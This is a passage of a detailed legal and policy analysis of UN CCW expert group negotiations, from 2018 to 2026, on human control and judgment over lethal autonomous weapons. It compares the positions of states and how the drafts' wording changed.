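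Compliance with IHL depends on what people decided and knew, as well as on what the weapon did. Suppose two commanders launch identical radar-hunting weapons into neighbouring areas, but only the first has looked at the intelligence and studied it. Even if both weapons happen to hit only military radars, the second commander has broken the duty to take feasible care. If the first commander's weapon had hit a civilian radar that nobody could have foreseen, the attack might still have been lawful.

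Israel could correctly reply that "comply with applicable IHL" includes the duty of care, so its wording already covers a careless commander. But the wording then depends on a human decision, and it's hard to see why the text should leave that decision out.

Israel's delegate described the draft's practical measures as tools that armies may use "in specific circumstances", and asked for the list to be introduced by saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items listed. Israel's version would keep the words "control and human judgment" but let armies decide which measures, if any, to take.

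### India: the label without the list

India's delegate was "comfortable with the label" of control and human judgment and agreed that compliance with IHL needs them, but objected to treating the measures as compulsory. The delegate did not consider them necessary "in and of themselves" and thought a state might adopt one or two. The delegate suggested the group's 2023 report as a model because it recommended measures "where necessary".

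India also asked how a substantial change to a mission differs from a minor one, which a commander needs to know in advance. The chair later replaced "substantial" with "material" in the hope of being clearer. The Indian delegate also said that people cannot always deactivate a weapon in time because its design may not allow it. This is true of some weapons, but governments choose those designs. Unlike Russia and Israel, India wanted to keep the draft's reference to ethical considerations.

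India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on LAWS in December 2023. The Assembly was mainly asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views, so the vote is weak evidence of India's views on human control.

### Türkiye: good policy, but not customary law

Türkiye argues that human control over the use of force is not "yet" a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Turkish delegate said on 1 September that a customary rule needs both consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires that practice. The delegate was in "full agreement" with human control as policy.

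This is a claim about the law as it stands, and it would allow a customary rule to develop later. Türkiye does not want the expert group to help bring one about, however. On 4 September the delegate denied that the text created any new legal standard or required constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the delegate also put these understandings on record:

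- Where the text says "must", it reflects only duties that a state already has. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, therefore takes on none of the protocol's duties.
- A weapon may act by itself within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier, including to navigate and protect itself.
- The group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

The practical reason for allowing earlier authorisation is that an enemy may jam a weapon's communications. Türkiye had argued three days before that weapons must keep enough autonomy to defend themselves and finish their missions when this happens. This would let the radar weapon attack for two hours without contact, as long as somebody had approved the box and the timer.

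Türkiye's statement makes it harder for a court or another state to cite Türkiye's consent as evidence that human control is becoming customary law, though it does not alter the text that other governments accepted. Türkiye probably made the statement largely for this legal effect.

### Which state holds which claim

| State | No new rule is needed | No common rule is possible | No rule should name a human role |
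|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | In part. It accepts human control as a general aim but leaves the methods to each state | No. Its own proposed text had human beings exercising control |
| Israel | Yes | In part. It says the right measures depend on the context | Nearly. It accepts the words but opposes a required human decision |
| India | It did not argue this in September 2026 | In part. It says one or two measures may be enough | No |
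| Türkiye | It opposes a binding instrument and any reading that adds to existing law | In part. It wants the text to allow for a wide range of contexts | Only as law. It supports human control as policy |

None of the four says outright that a common rule is impossible. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the secretary-general's summary of governments' replies, records the view that a single standard of human control would not be "appropriate", but does not name the state that holds it. Variation in methods is weak support for that view, because proportionality is also a common rule and commanders apply it differently in every attack.

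Russia's position is also hard to reconcile with its June 2026 paper, in which it said that a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law applies to military AI is a "necessary precondition" for states to meet their obligations. That understanding would presumably have to cover the human role the law requires.

### What the existing duties assume about people

Several delegations replied that the legal duties that apply in an attack already presuppose a person who can carry them out. Russia accepts this premise. Its June paper says that the requirements of international law "apply to humans rather than to machines". Its 2019 paper listed restrictions already found in international law, including that a person planning the operation decides whether and how to use LAWS. Russia and Israel agree that existing law is sufficient but disagree about what it contains, since Israel denies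 that IHL requires a human determination.

The rest of the reply is that this person must be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. A commander needs some idea of what the weapon will hit to weigh civilian harm, and some way to limit that harm. The ICRC's delegate argued for control over a weapon's effects on this basis, saying that it was not a new rule because existing law already requires users "to be able to anticipate, direct and limit" those effects. Denmark's delegate accepted that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but said that using an autonomous weapon "always requires some form of human involvement".

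Human control can be a means of complying with international humanitarian law (IHL) and still be necessary. In March 2026, Egypt proposed wording under which human judgement and control "is required" in order "to ensure compliance with IHL". Its delegate presented this as a way to bridge the gap with governments that feared a standalone legal norm.

This argument refutes the claim that no rule should name a human role, but it does little to refute the claim that no new rule is needed. It also does not settle how much control is enough. A government that wants a person to decide on each target, even when the weapon would obey IHL without that decision, still needs a new rule.

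Israel can answer that a commander who studies the area and sets sensible limits has done everything the law requires before launch. That may well be right for an attack on military radars on an empty coast. The answer is less convincing if civilians are likely to arrive during the two hours and the weapon has no radio link. The duty of precautions also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who expects civilians may have to use one that somebody can call back.

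## The UN expert group, 2018 to 2023: “human-machine interaction”

For several years the expert group used the phrase "human-machine interaction", which governments could accept whether or not they wanted human control to be a legal duty. Delegations agreed in 2017 that they needed to study human-machine interaction further, according to Digital Watch, and the group put it on the agenda for 2018. As the name of a topic, the phrase did not commit anyone to a position, so it was useful when delegations could not choose between "control" and "judgment".

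### The chair's chart of 2018

In 2018 the group's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, showed delegations a chart of the points in a weapon's life at which people act on it. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) calls this chart the "sunrise slide". The chart began with four points, and delegations suggested adding one before them and one after. The right-hand column of the table applies the resulting list to the radar-hunting weapon.

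| Point | Stage in the 2018 report | What people might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Political direction before development | Ministers decide whether the armed forces should have such a weapon |
| 1 | Research and development | Engineers write the target profile and decide whether to fit a radio link |
| 2 | Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers measure how often the weapon mistakes a civilian radar for a military one |
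| 3 | Deployment, training, command and control | Officers train the crew, and a commander sets the box and the timer |
| 4 | Use and abort | An operator launches the weapon and recalls it if there is a link |
| 5 | Assessment after use | Investigators find out what the weapon hit |

A solid line on the chart showed that national rules could cover all of these points, while international rules might cover only some.

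Gill also listed the words that delegations were using for the human role. The list had four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" and "appropriate") and eight nouns (including "control", "judgment", "involvement" and "supervision"), which make 192 possible phrases. "Interaction" was not one of the eight nouns, so using it did not require any delegation to accept a rival's word.

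Gill wrote in his summary of the debate, for which he alone was responsible, that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept", although some saw difficulties with it. In the conclusions they all adopted, delegations referred to the "human-machine interface" and human responsibility, and agreed to keep discussing the "extent and quality" of human-machine interaction.

Discussion of the chart also revealed a disagreement about engineers. Some delegations said that people already exert human control during research and development, which would make an engineer's work part of the control over an attack. The summary also records a more modest view, that designers must make it possible for an operator "to actually exercise control" while the weapon is running.

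One weapon presented to the group was an anti-tank artillery system with sensor-fused munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. People had acted at nearly every point on the chart, but none of them could intervene when the weapon selected a tank.

### The guiding principle of 2019

The group adopted ten "possible guiding principles" in August 2018, none of which mentioned human-machine interaction. Delegations added an eleventh in August 2019, at a session that ended at 03:08, according to Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW* (2019). The CCW parties endorsed all eleven that November.

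Under the new principle, which became paragraph (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons "is in compliance with applicable international law, in particular IHL". The interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle". When deciding its "quality and extent", states should consider a range of factors, including the "operational context" and the weapon's overall characteristics and capabilities.

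"Ensure" is the most demanding word here. An operator who types in coordinates has interacted with the weapon, but that does not satisfy the principle if the attack is unlawful. However, "should" makes the principle a recommendation, while the preceding paragraph, on human responsibility for decisions to use weapons, uses "must". The introduction further weakens all the principles, because states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

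A state that accepts paragraph (c) therefore agrees that some interaction should take place, that it should make the weapon's use lawful, and that the right amount depends on the circumstances. The principle sets no minimum and does not specify who should interact with the machine. It also does not require that person to act at any particular stage or to be able to limit or stop the weapon. The commander of the radar mission could set a box 20 km or 200 km across and comply either way, as long as the attack was lawful.

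Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) called the paragraph a useful addition because it tied interaction to the law, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Richard Moyes, who wrote the commentary, thought the reference to operational context implied that at least some interaction should happen when people can take that context into account. But he noted that "operational context" might mean one particular operation or something as broad as knowing that the weapon will be used at sea. The ICRC (2019) also welcomed the principle.

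Delegations also used the word "judgement" in the 2019 report. According to Digital Watch, they agreed in a separate conclusion that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons is lawful. Although they had already agreed that human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use, they listed the type and degree of interaction required as a matter for further clarification.

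### Little agreement from 2020 to 2022

States soon interpreted the phrase according to their own preferences. At least three-quarters of those that commented on the principles in 2020 treated human control as central to human-machine interaction, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). The organisation campaigns for a treaty and considers "control" the stronger word, so it had an interest in the count. Still, the result suggests that many governments had accepted the word "interaction" without giving up "control".

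In a summary of the 2020 work, the chair proposed, as a possible basis for consensus, that states ensure a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context. States could do this through constraints on the weapon, limits on how people use it, and the required interaction between person and machine. Judgement was now the duty, and interaction was one of several ways to fulfil it. This would have resolved much of what the 2019 principle left open, because an operator or commander, rather than an engineer, had to exercise the judgement. But delegations never adopted the proposal.

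In 2021 the group held three sessions and again failed to agree on conclusions. Its discussions of human-machine interaction are recorded only in another chair's summary.

The group did reach consensus on its 2022 report, mainly because the report contains very little. The conclusions in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) take up four paragraphs. The first three cover the group's mandate, the proposals under discussion and points the group had already agreed. The fourth covers state responsibility and adds that "humans responsible for the planning and conducting of attacks" must comply with IHL. None of the four contains the words "control", "judgment" or "interaction".

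That sentence about humans is usefully narrower than the 2019 principle because it concerns people who plan and carry out attacks, so an engineer's involvement would not satisfy it. However, it only requires those people to obey the law. It does not require them to know anything about the weapon or have any power over it.

Outside the formal conclusions, "interaction" was also used in a narrower sense. UNIDIR (2022) described three ways to control an autonomous weapon: through the weapon's own parameters, through the environment in which people use it, and through human-machine interaction during use. The 2019 principle instead uses "interaction" as the general term, and it can happen at any stage. A radar weapon with no radio link therefore has no interaction after launch in UNIDIR's sense, but the commander's work before launch could count as interaction under the principle.

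The broad version suited some governments. In a paper published by the United Nations (2022), Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States reaffirmed the 2019 principle in its original words.

### The 2023 report: practical limits, but no "human" control

The chair's closing remarks (United Nations, 2023) show that by March 2023 the group's topic had become "Human-Machine Interaction / Human Control / Human Judgment". That year's chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then tried to write more definite wording. His draft of 6 May, *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2023), contained two provisions on the subject.

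The first provision said that human-machine interaction in the use of these weapons "must be consistent with international law". It covered the use of the weapon instead of its whole life. "Must" was stronger than the "should" of 2019, but interaction only had to be consistent with the law, whereas under the 2019 principle it should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful.

The second had more practical effect. Under it, those responsible for using a weapon "must be in a position, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control" it, as necessary to comply with IHL. According to Boulanin's chapter *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, the American and British delegations objected that IHL does not require anyone to be in a position to interrupt a weapon. They said the draft would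 hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than other weapons.

Neither provision survived. After several revisions, which removed the word "human", delegations agreed that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law, in particular IHL". Austria regretted the removal, but Boulanin describes it as a concession needed to keep any explicit reference to control. On a literal reading, a boundary enforced by software could meet the sentence's requirement for control.

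The official French version of the adopted text, the United Nations' *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), shows that the control is over the weapon systems themselves. The phrase "human-machine interaction" does not appear in the conclusions, although the group recalled the 2019 principles. The only people the conclusions call "human" are the operators who should receive training.

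The report did keep the practical limits. According to a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states should, "when necessary", limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the "duration, geographical scope and scale" of its operation. They should also train and instruct the operators.

| | Guiding principle (c), 2019 | Report of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | "Human-machine interaction" | "Control", without "human" |
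| Link to the law | Interaction "should ensure" that use is lawful | Control "is needed to uphold compliance" |
| What people act on | The machine, in "various forms" | The weapon systems |
| Stage | "Various stages of the life cycle" | None given for control; states must comply with the law throughout the life cycle |
| Practical limits | None | Types of targets, duration, area and scale |
| Who decides how much is enough | Left open; states should consider context and the weapon's characteristics | Left open; limits apply "when necessary" |
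| Power to stop the weapon | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; the May draft had included it |

The 2023 text is more useful for the radar mission. It covers the target profile, the timer and the box, and "scale" could include a cap on the number of strikes. An outsider could at least ask the commander what the limits were. But the text gives no figures, and a state could decide that a particular limit was unnecessary.

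Campaigners attacked this discretion. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, wrote that such caveats "turn commitments into suggestions". Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) argued that the paragraph might even weaken existing law. The wording is odd because the law already requires any limit that is necessary for an attack to be lawful, so "should" is too weak. But the same paragraph opens with the requirement that states comply with international law, so the weaker verb does not release a commander from any duty.

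The ICRC was more positive about the limits. It called them important and said that users must take these steps to comply with IHL, but it wanted states to make them more specific. It was much more critical of the report's prohibition, which covers only weapons "incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL and so, in its view, added nothing to existing law.

The draft had also called for weapons to be predictable, understandable and traceable. Boulanin found it notable that Britain and the United States were among the governments most opposed to this, since both had adopted similar principles at home. They argued that the draft's principles did not come from IHL. Russia and Israel wanted to delete them for the same reason.

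### What the compromise achieved, and what it allowed

The first argument for the word "interaction" is that the group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a text. The United States argued in 2018 that control should not be an end in itself, and Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", but neither blocked the 2019 principle. Attempts to agree on more in 2020 and 2021 failed. The 2019 principle was vague, but later chairs could build on it because every government had accepted it.

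Critics thought keeping everyone in the talks mostly helped governments that wanted no treaty. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) described the limits agreed that year as a way for Russia and the United States to "keep other states on the hook", because agreeing to nothing would have made a rival process more likely. A second process began anyway on 1 November 2023, when a committee of the UN General Assembly, where states can vote, approved an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Boulanin notes that Britain, France and the United States supported it on condition that it named the expert group as the main forum.

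A better argument for the wording is that it drew attention to the whole life of the weapon. An operator cannot recall a radar weapon if engineers never fitted a receiver, and a commander cannot choose a sensible box without knowing how often the weapon makes mistakes. Both depend on work done years before the attack, which a rule about the operator alone would miss. This is why some delegations in 2018 warned against treating a "human in the loop" as a "silver bullet".

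The main objection to the principle also comes from this breadth. If interaction may happen at "various stages" and no stage is compulsory, a government can count the work of designers and testers as enough. In practice somebody will nearly always launch the weapon too, so the real danger is that they launch a carefully designed weapon without much thought. The principle sets no minimum for what the person launching the weapon must know.

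Moyes worried that a commander might be accountable for a weapon under the chain of command, yet not reasonably responsible for what it did, because the armed forces had authorised it to operate with too much freedom. If the forces approve the radar weapon for boxes 200 km across, a commander who uses one as approved may have no realistic way to foresee which civilian radars are inside. Moyes feared that responsibility and accountability could become so widely distributed that neither would "really fall anywhere at all". He thought British and Australian working papers were heading in this direction.

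Some delegations had already replied to this concern in 2018. They said that spreading human control across many points does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every point. That helps an investigator find out who approved the target profile and who set the box. It helps people living near the radars less, because a person can be accountable for an attack even if no one was able to prevent it.

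Another reply is that the text of the principle implies design alone is rarely enough, except perhaps for a weapon whose surroundings hardly vary. Under the principle, interaction should ensure lawful use, and states should consider the operational context, which an engineer usually cannot know in advance. This is the better reading, but a government can weaken it by defining the context broadly enough.

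Defenders can also say that the principles were only meant to guide further work, so it is unfair to criticise one of them for not being a finished rule. Moyes agreed about their purpose, but pointed out that France and Germany had republished the eleven principles through a group of states called the Alliance for Multilateralism, and so could claim to have delivered the political declaration they had promised. Reaching Critical Will had warned in 2018 that governments could later use such documents to limit discussion.

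The term "human-machine interaction" could have set a stricter standard. In its response to the 2023 report, the ICRC asked for requirements on human-machine interaction that would ensure "effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation". A radar weapon that nobody can contact after launch would not meet those requirements, although it could meet the 2019 principle.

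## The UN expert group, 2024 to 2026: from “judgement and control” to the adopted text

In its 2023 report, the expert group agreed that "control" was needed but did not say that people had to exercise it. Over the next three years, delegations restored the reference to people, added "judgment" alongside "control", and then argued about which of the two nouns "human" should modify. The chair's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 uses "control and human judgment".

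Even the earlier phrase, "judgement and control", was a compromise. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Sweden's delegate recalled that "meaningful human control" had had broad support for many years, and that Sweden and many others had accepted "judgement and control" as a concession. Belgium's delegate made the same point that afternoon. In effect, the compromise combined the American noun, "judgment", with "control", the noun most other states wanted.

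Much of the evidence for the final week comes from unofficial transcripts made by speech-recognition software. The chair told delegates on 31 August that the secretariat had not checked them for accuracy, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The software prints "LAWS" as "laws" and sometimes "para" as "power". When Norway's delegate read out a proposal, the software recorded "through the operation of the system", although the delegate later defended the word "throughout". Quotations from the debate are therefore less certain than quotations from the written drafts.

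### How the drafts changed

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists rolling texts from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and a background paper by the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control and the critical functions of LAWS". The paper's title links human judgement and control to the critical functions, which are identifying, selecting and attacking a target. The link was still under discussion on 5 September 2025, when the chair issued "additional thoughts" on those functions.

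By the CCW GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025, the emphasis had moved away from the critical functions themselves. Judgement and control were now meant to make "the use and effects" of a weapon lawful. The text mentioned the critical functions only in requiring a human to assess legal obligations, especially with regard to the effects of those functions. A weapon could therefore choose its own target, provided that people had addressed the possible consequences.

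Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the December draft also moved the phrase from Box II to Box III. Box II covered existing IHL, and Box III contained rules written for LAWS. In Box II, the phrase could be read as a statement that the law already requires human judgement and control, which the United States, Israel and Türkiye deny. Moving it to Box III allowed governments to accept it without conceding anything about existing law, but also made it look more like a new requirement.

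The chair's next version, dated 5 June 2026, had no boxes, so the phrase's position was no longer as clear a signal. That version became the substantive part of the draft report of 7 July. On 11 August the chair circulated "additional suggestions" based on consultations held in June. These reversed the order of the nouns. UNODA (2026) lists a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

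| Version | Words for the human role | What accompanied them |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | States "should ensure" it through listed measures |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026, as delegates cited it | "human judgment and control" | A statement that this "does not imply constant direct human control" |
| Chair's suggestions, 11 August 2026 | "control and human judgment" | People exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use will comply with IHL |
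| Revised draft, 3 September 2026, as the chair described it | Wording based on the previous evening's talks | Changes to make it "understood as a standalone provision" |
| Final report, 4 September 2026, as Türkiye's delegate cited it that day | "control and human judgment" | Türkiye's recorded view that the words add nothing to existing IHL |

The main sentence no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph listed the factors that people should consider. The US delegation, which had objected to the adjective, welcomed the change as a chance to spell out what "context-appropriate" meant, but Cuba's delegate wanted the adjective restored.

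Delegations also disagreed about which law the human role was supposed to uphold. The August text referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Israel and Türkiye wanted IHL alone, while Chile's delegate wanted the wider reference partly because police forces might use these weapons. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, objected to the words "in particular" because IHL either applies or does not.

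According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair took wording from the convention's preamble for the paragraph on lawful use, and aligned the human-role paragraph with it. The US delegate had proposed the preamble's phrase, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", two days earlier. The phrase is broader than IHL, since it can include human rights law and the law on state responsibility, but it gives little help to someone facing a police weapon in peacetime.

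### Which weapons need a human role

The paragraphs on the human role apply only to weapons that fit the group's characterization of LAWS in paragraph 25. The ICRC (2026) called that paragraph the foundation for everything after it and urged states not to let it be "weakened or reduced in scope".

Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put several understandings on record, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. One was that the characterization depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore covered even if its main function is reconnaissance.

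The characterization excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or a specific group of targets, such as the chair's example of a particular formation they had identified. Choosing only a category of target does not exclude the weapon, because the system still selects which objects in that category to attack. The human-role paragraphs therefore cover the weapon that searches for radars inside a commander's 20 km box, but not a missile sent at one known convoy, which IHL still governs.

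Brazil's delegate worried that this exclusion would cover cases where a commander chose a specific vehicle but had no idea where it would be, or who would be near it, when the weapon arrived. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore's delegate replied that nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy will do, and proposed that people need only take the anticipated circumstances into account. China's delegate pointed out that armies have had passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons never know the exact moment of attack. The chair's understandings on 4 September addressed who chooses the target, but not how much that person has to know about the moment of attack.

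### Why the word order mattered

The chair explained the change in word order on the morning of 1 September. According to the United Nations transcript, several delegations had found that placing "human" directly before "control" made the phrase ambiguous. The adjective can describe both nouns in "human judgment and control", but only the second in "control and human judgment". The United States, Britain, Israel, Australia, Japan and South Korea supported the change.

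Portugal's delegate objected that the new order could mean that "control could be exercised without a human in the loop". In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate argued that measures of control are as human as judgments. The delegate said that people set the area, duration and target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things".

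Other delegations cared more about the order of the two nouns. Egypt's delegate argued that judgment determines what the law requires and control then puts it into effect. If control comes first, a state might declare a weapon compliant because its technical controls work, with human judgment "reduced to an afterthought". Sri Lanka's delegate connected the order to criminal law. Courts convict people of war crimes based on what they intended and knew, so if control becomes purely technical, it is much harder to hold a commander responsible when an algorithm fails.

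Listing control before judgment does not mean that people exercise them in that order. Japan's delegate supported the reversed wording while agreeing with the African Group that judgment comes first. Portugal's objection is stronger, because which nouns an adjective modifies could determine whether a boundary enforced by software counts as control without any human involvement.

The chair had tried to meet that objection in the next sentence, where "human beings" exercised the control, and called the two sentences a "package deal". Greece's delegate accepted the new word order because of the second sentence. Italy, Bulgaria and Norway were also willing to accept it as part of a package, and Germany's delegate thought the content mattered more than the order. But Norway and several others disliked the rest of the second sentence.

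### A decision before launch, or a power that lasts

Under the August text, people could exercise control directly or indirectly if they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. The chair meant this condition to make the text stricter by allowing indirect control only when someone had determined this.

Pakistan's delegate thought the determination "could become a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it", according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan therefore distinguished between deciding carefully and being able to restrain the weapon.

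New Zealand's delegate suggested a small fix, under which people would determine that the use "will be carried out in compliance" with IHL. This wording ties the decision more closely to how armed forces then conduct the attack. The ICRC's delegate shared New Zealand's concern that compliance should not stop at the determination.

Ireland proposed a bigger change, which its delegate read out twice on the morning of 1 September. The United Nations transcript records the proposal as follows:

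- The text would say outright that the human role "does not imply constant direct human control".
- However people exercise control, they "must retain the judgment necessary" to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances.
- They "must retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation".

The Irish delegate wanted to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely" and said that states already meet this standard in practice.

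Most of the objections concerned the phrase "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate cited air defences that have only seconds to react, and thought the phrase implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. The delegate also wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, because the legality of an attack under IHL depends on what people could expect and does not require perfect prediction.

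Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a "point of no return", after which nobody can abort the attack. Finland wanted to delete the words about the whole operation, as Germany's delegate had suggested that morning.

Norway's delegate replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant direct control. Norway read it to mean that when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply its outcome to the weapon "at whatever time that judgment is required". Norway also proposed an addition so that people would keep this capacity "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

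This reply deals fairly well with Singapore's example. A ship's crew decides when to switch on its automatic defences and must reconsider if an airliner approaches, but the law does not require a new decision about every incoming missile. Norway's reading requires the crew to be able to act on those decisions, perhaps by switching the defences off, but it does not require anyone to react in the last few seconds of a missile's approach.

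Finland's example is harder, because new facts can emerge after the point of no return. The duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, so existing law does not require a commander to recall a shell in its last second of flight. A government could make the same argument about a radar-hunting weapon with no radio link. But a two-hour search is a much longer time to have no means of correction than a shell's last second. Norway's reference to changing circumstances at least obliges a state to consider that difference.

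The ICRC's distinction between controlling a weapon and controlling its effects also helps to clarify Ireland's proposal. Suppose a weapon is confined to a geographic box for two hours, and nobody can reach it after launch. These limits give effect to the launch decision for the whole mission. That arguably satisfies Ireland's text, which requires the capacity to give effect to "that judgment". But the limits cannot give effect to a new judgment, for example after a civilian radar arrives halfway through. Norway's addition covers this case, so it is stricter than Ireland's text, even though Norway presented its reading as a reassurance.

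If the group had made Finland's proposed cut of six words, a commander who set sensible limits before launch could have claimed to have met the requirement in full. The cut could therefore have changed whether the radar mission complied. France's delegate nevertheless found the idea of giving effect to a judgment promising, and Denmark, Panama, Colombia and Ecuador also saw merit in Ireland's proposal. Israel's delegate had "serious concerns" about it, and South Korea's delegate wanted more time to understand what it meant to "retain" a capacity.

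### Are the listed measures duties or options?

A list of practical measures followed the general sentence. The table compares the December draft with the August suggestions and with the changes the chair announced on 3 September.

| Subject | December 2025 | August 2026 | Announced on 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | States "should ensure" human judgement and control through the measures | The measures "include inter alia" those listed | Apparently only changes of style |
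| Chain of command | A responsible chain, a human assessment of legal obligations, and regard for ethics | Kept | Split into two items |
| Limits on effects | Types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements removed | Apparently close to the 2023 report, with clarifications |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot "significantly" change its parameters without a human | No substantial change unless a human makes or authorises it | "Material" instead of "substantial" |
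| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Timely deactivation or neutralisation | No change |
| Location and targets | A defined perimeter, and military objects only | Removed | No return |

In December the measures were worded as recommendations, using the verb "should". In August the chair deliberately avoided both "must" and "should" because delegations disagreed about whether the measures served human control or compliance with IHL. The chair responded by linking the measures to both.

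Egypt's delegate complained that the new list had no verb of obligation and no addressee, so states could treat the measures as aspirations. Bangladesh's delegate said that three expressions, "include inter alia", "can limit" and "taking into account", might turn safeguards into options. Belgium wanted the list to be mandatory but not exhaustive. The ICRC's delegate went furthest, saying that autonomous weapons need all of the measures, even though the details will vary. In the ICRC's view, the human assessment puts judgment into practice, and the other measures put control into practice.

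South Korea's delegate viewed the measures as examples whose feasibility depends on the circumstances. Canada, Australia, Finland and the Czech Republic took similar positions, and France's delegate said the measures are "not always all necessary".

Norway's delegate called the August wording "quite clever", because it "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but would accept the same ambiguity: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." Both delegates could see that clearer wording might be less favourable to them.

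Some of the cuts mattered more than the verb. Egypt's delegate called the limit on the number of engagements one of the few "quantifiable and verifiable safeguards" in the text, since an outsider can count strikes. The chair removed it partly because the "scale" of an operation already covers it. Italy's delegate also feared that such a limit could lead to "the proliferation of systems", presumably because an army could send several weapons with low limits instead of one with a high limit. That is a real weakness, but the limit on each weapon's area has it too, and that limit stayed in the text.

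According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC wanted to bring back a rule limiting the weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A tank is always a military object, but a bridge or a school may become a lawful target because of its location or use, and may stop being one while the weapon is on its way. The rule would reduce the risk that circumstances change after launch, which Ireland and Norway also had in mind.

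Belgium's delegate pointed out that "a human" in the rule on changes to the mission could be any human, including an employee of the manufacturer who approves a change that the weapon has proposed. Belgium wanted to specify a human "operating the system". New Zealand's delegate proposed replacing "substantially" with "materially" to cover small changes with important effects, and the chair used "material" in the revised draft.

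The adopted text does not appear to make every measure a duty. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraphs that use "must". The list included paragraph 37, on legal reviews, but not paragraph 36, which by then contained the measures. (They had been in paragraph 38 in August and in paragraph 37 a day earlier.) The delegate said the list was incomplete, so the omission is not conclusive, but it fits the chair's decision to avoid such verbs.

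Like the limits agreed in 2023, the weaker wording does not release a commander from anything IHL already requires. But states have not agreed on wording that would oblige them to take all the measures whenever they use an autonomous weapon.

The chair faced the same difficulty with a paragraph asking states not to make or acquire weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The chair deleted the paragraph. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not make restoring the paragraph a condition for accepting the report.

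### What delegations accepted

Switzerland's delegate called the revised draft a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward. Belgium's delegate found it far from perfect but acceptable, and said that "the only way to build from here is up". After a week of hearing that the group was almost there, South Korea's delegate said it had arrived. Two days earlier, Egypt had warned that it would be better to admit that more work was needed than to agree on language "emptied of the substance". Egypt could have blocked consensus, as any party can, but evidently did not think the final text was bad enough to do so.

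Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Supporters of a treaty had a practical reason to be generous, because rejecting the text as too weak would have left them without an agreed basis for a treaty at the review conference.

In the revised draft, the group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The chair presented the adopted report to the conference's preparatory committee as the end of "an intensive three-year period of work", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

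### The review conference of November 2026

Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of three observer states and 39 parties, including France, Germany and Pakistan. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. Those 66 are slightly more than half of the convention's 128 parties.

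Governments wanted different things from the conference. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiating a binding protocol. China had said in 2025 that such negotiations should wait, and Russia and the United States opposed a mandate for them. Türkiye wanted any document to be a "framework capturing areas of convergence".

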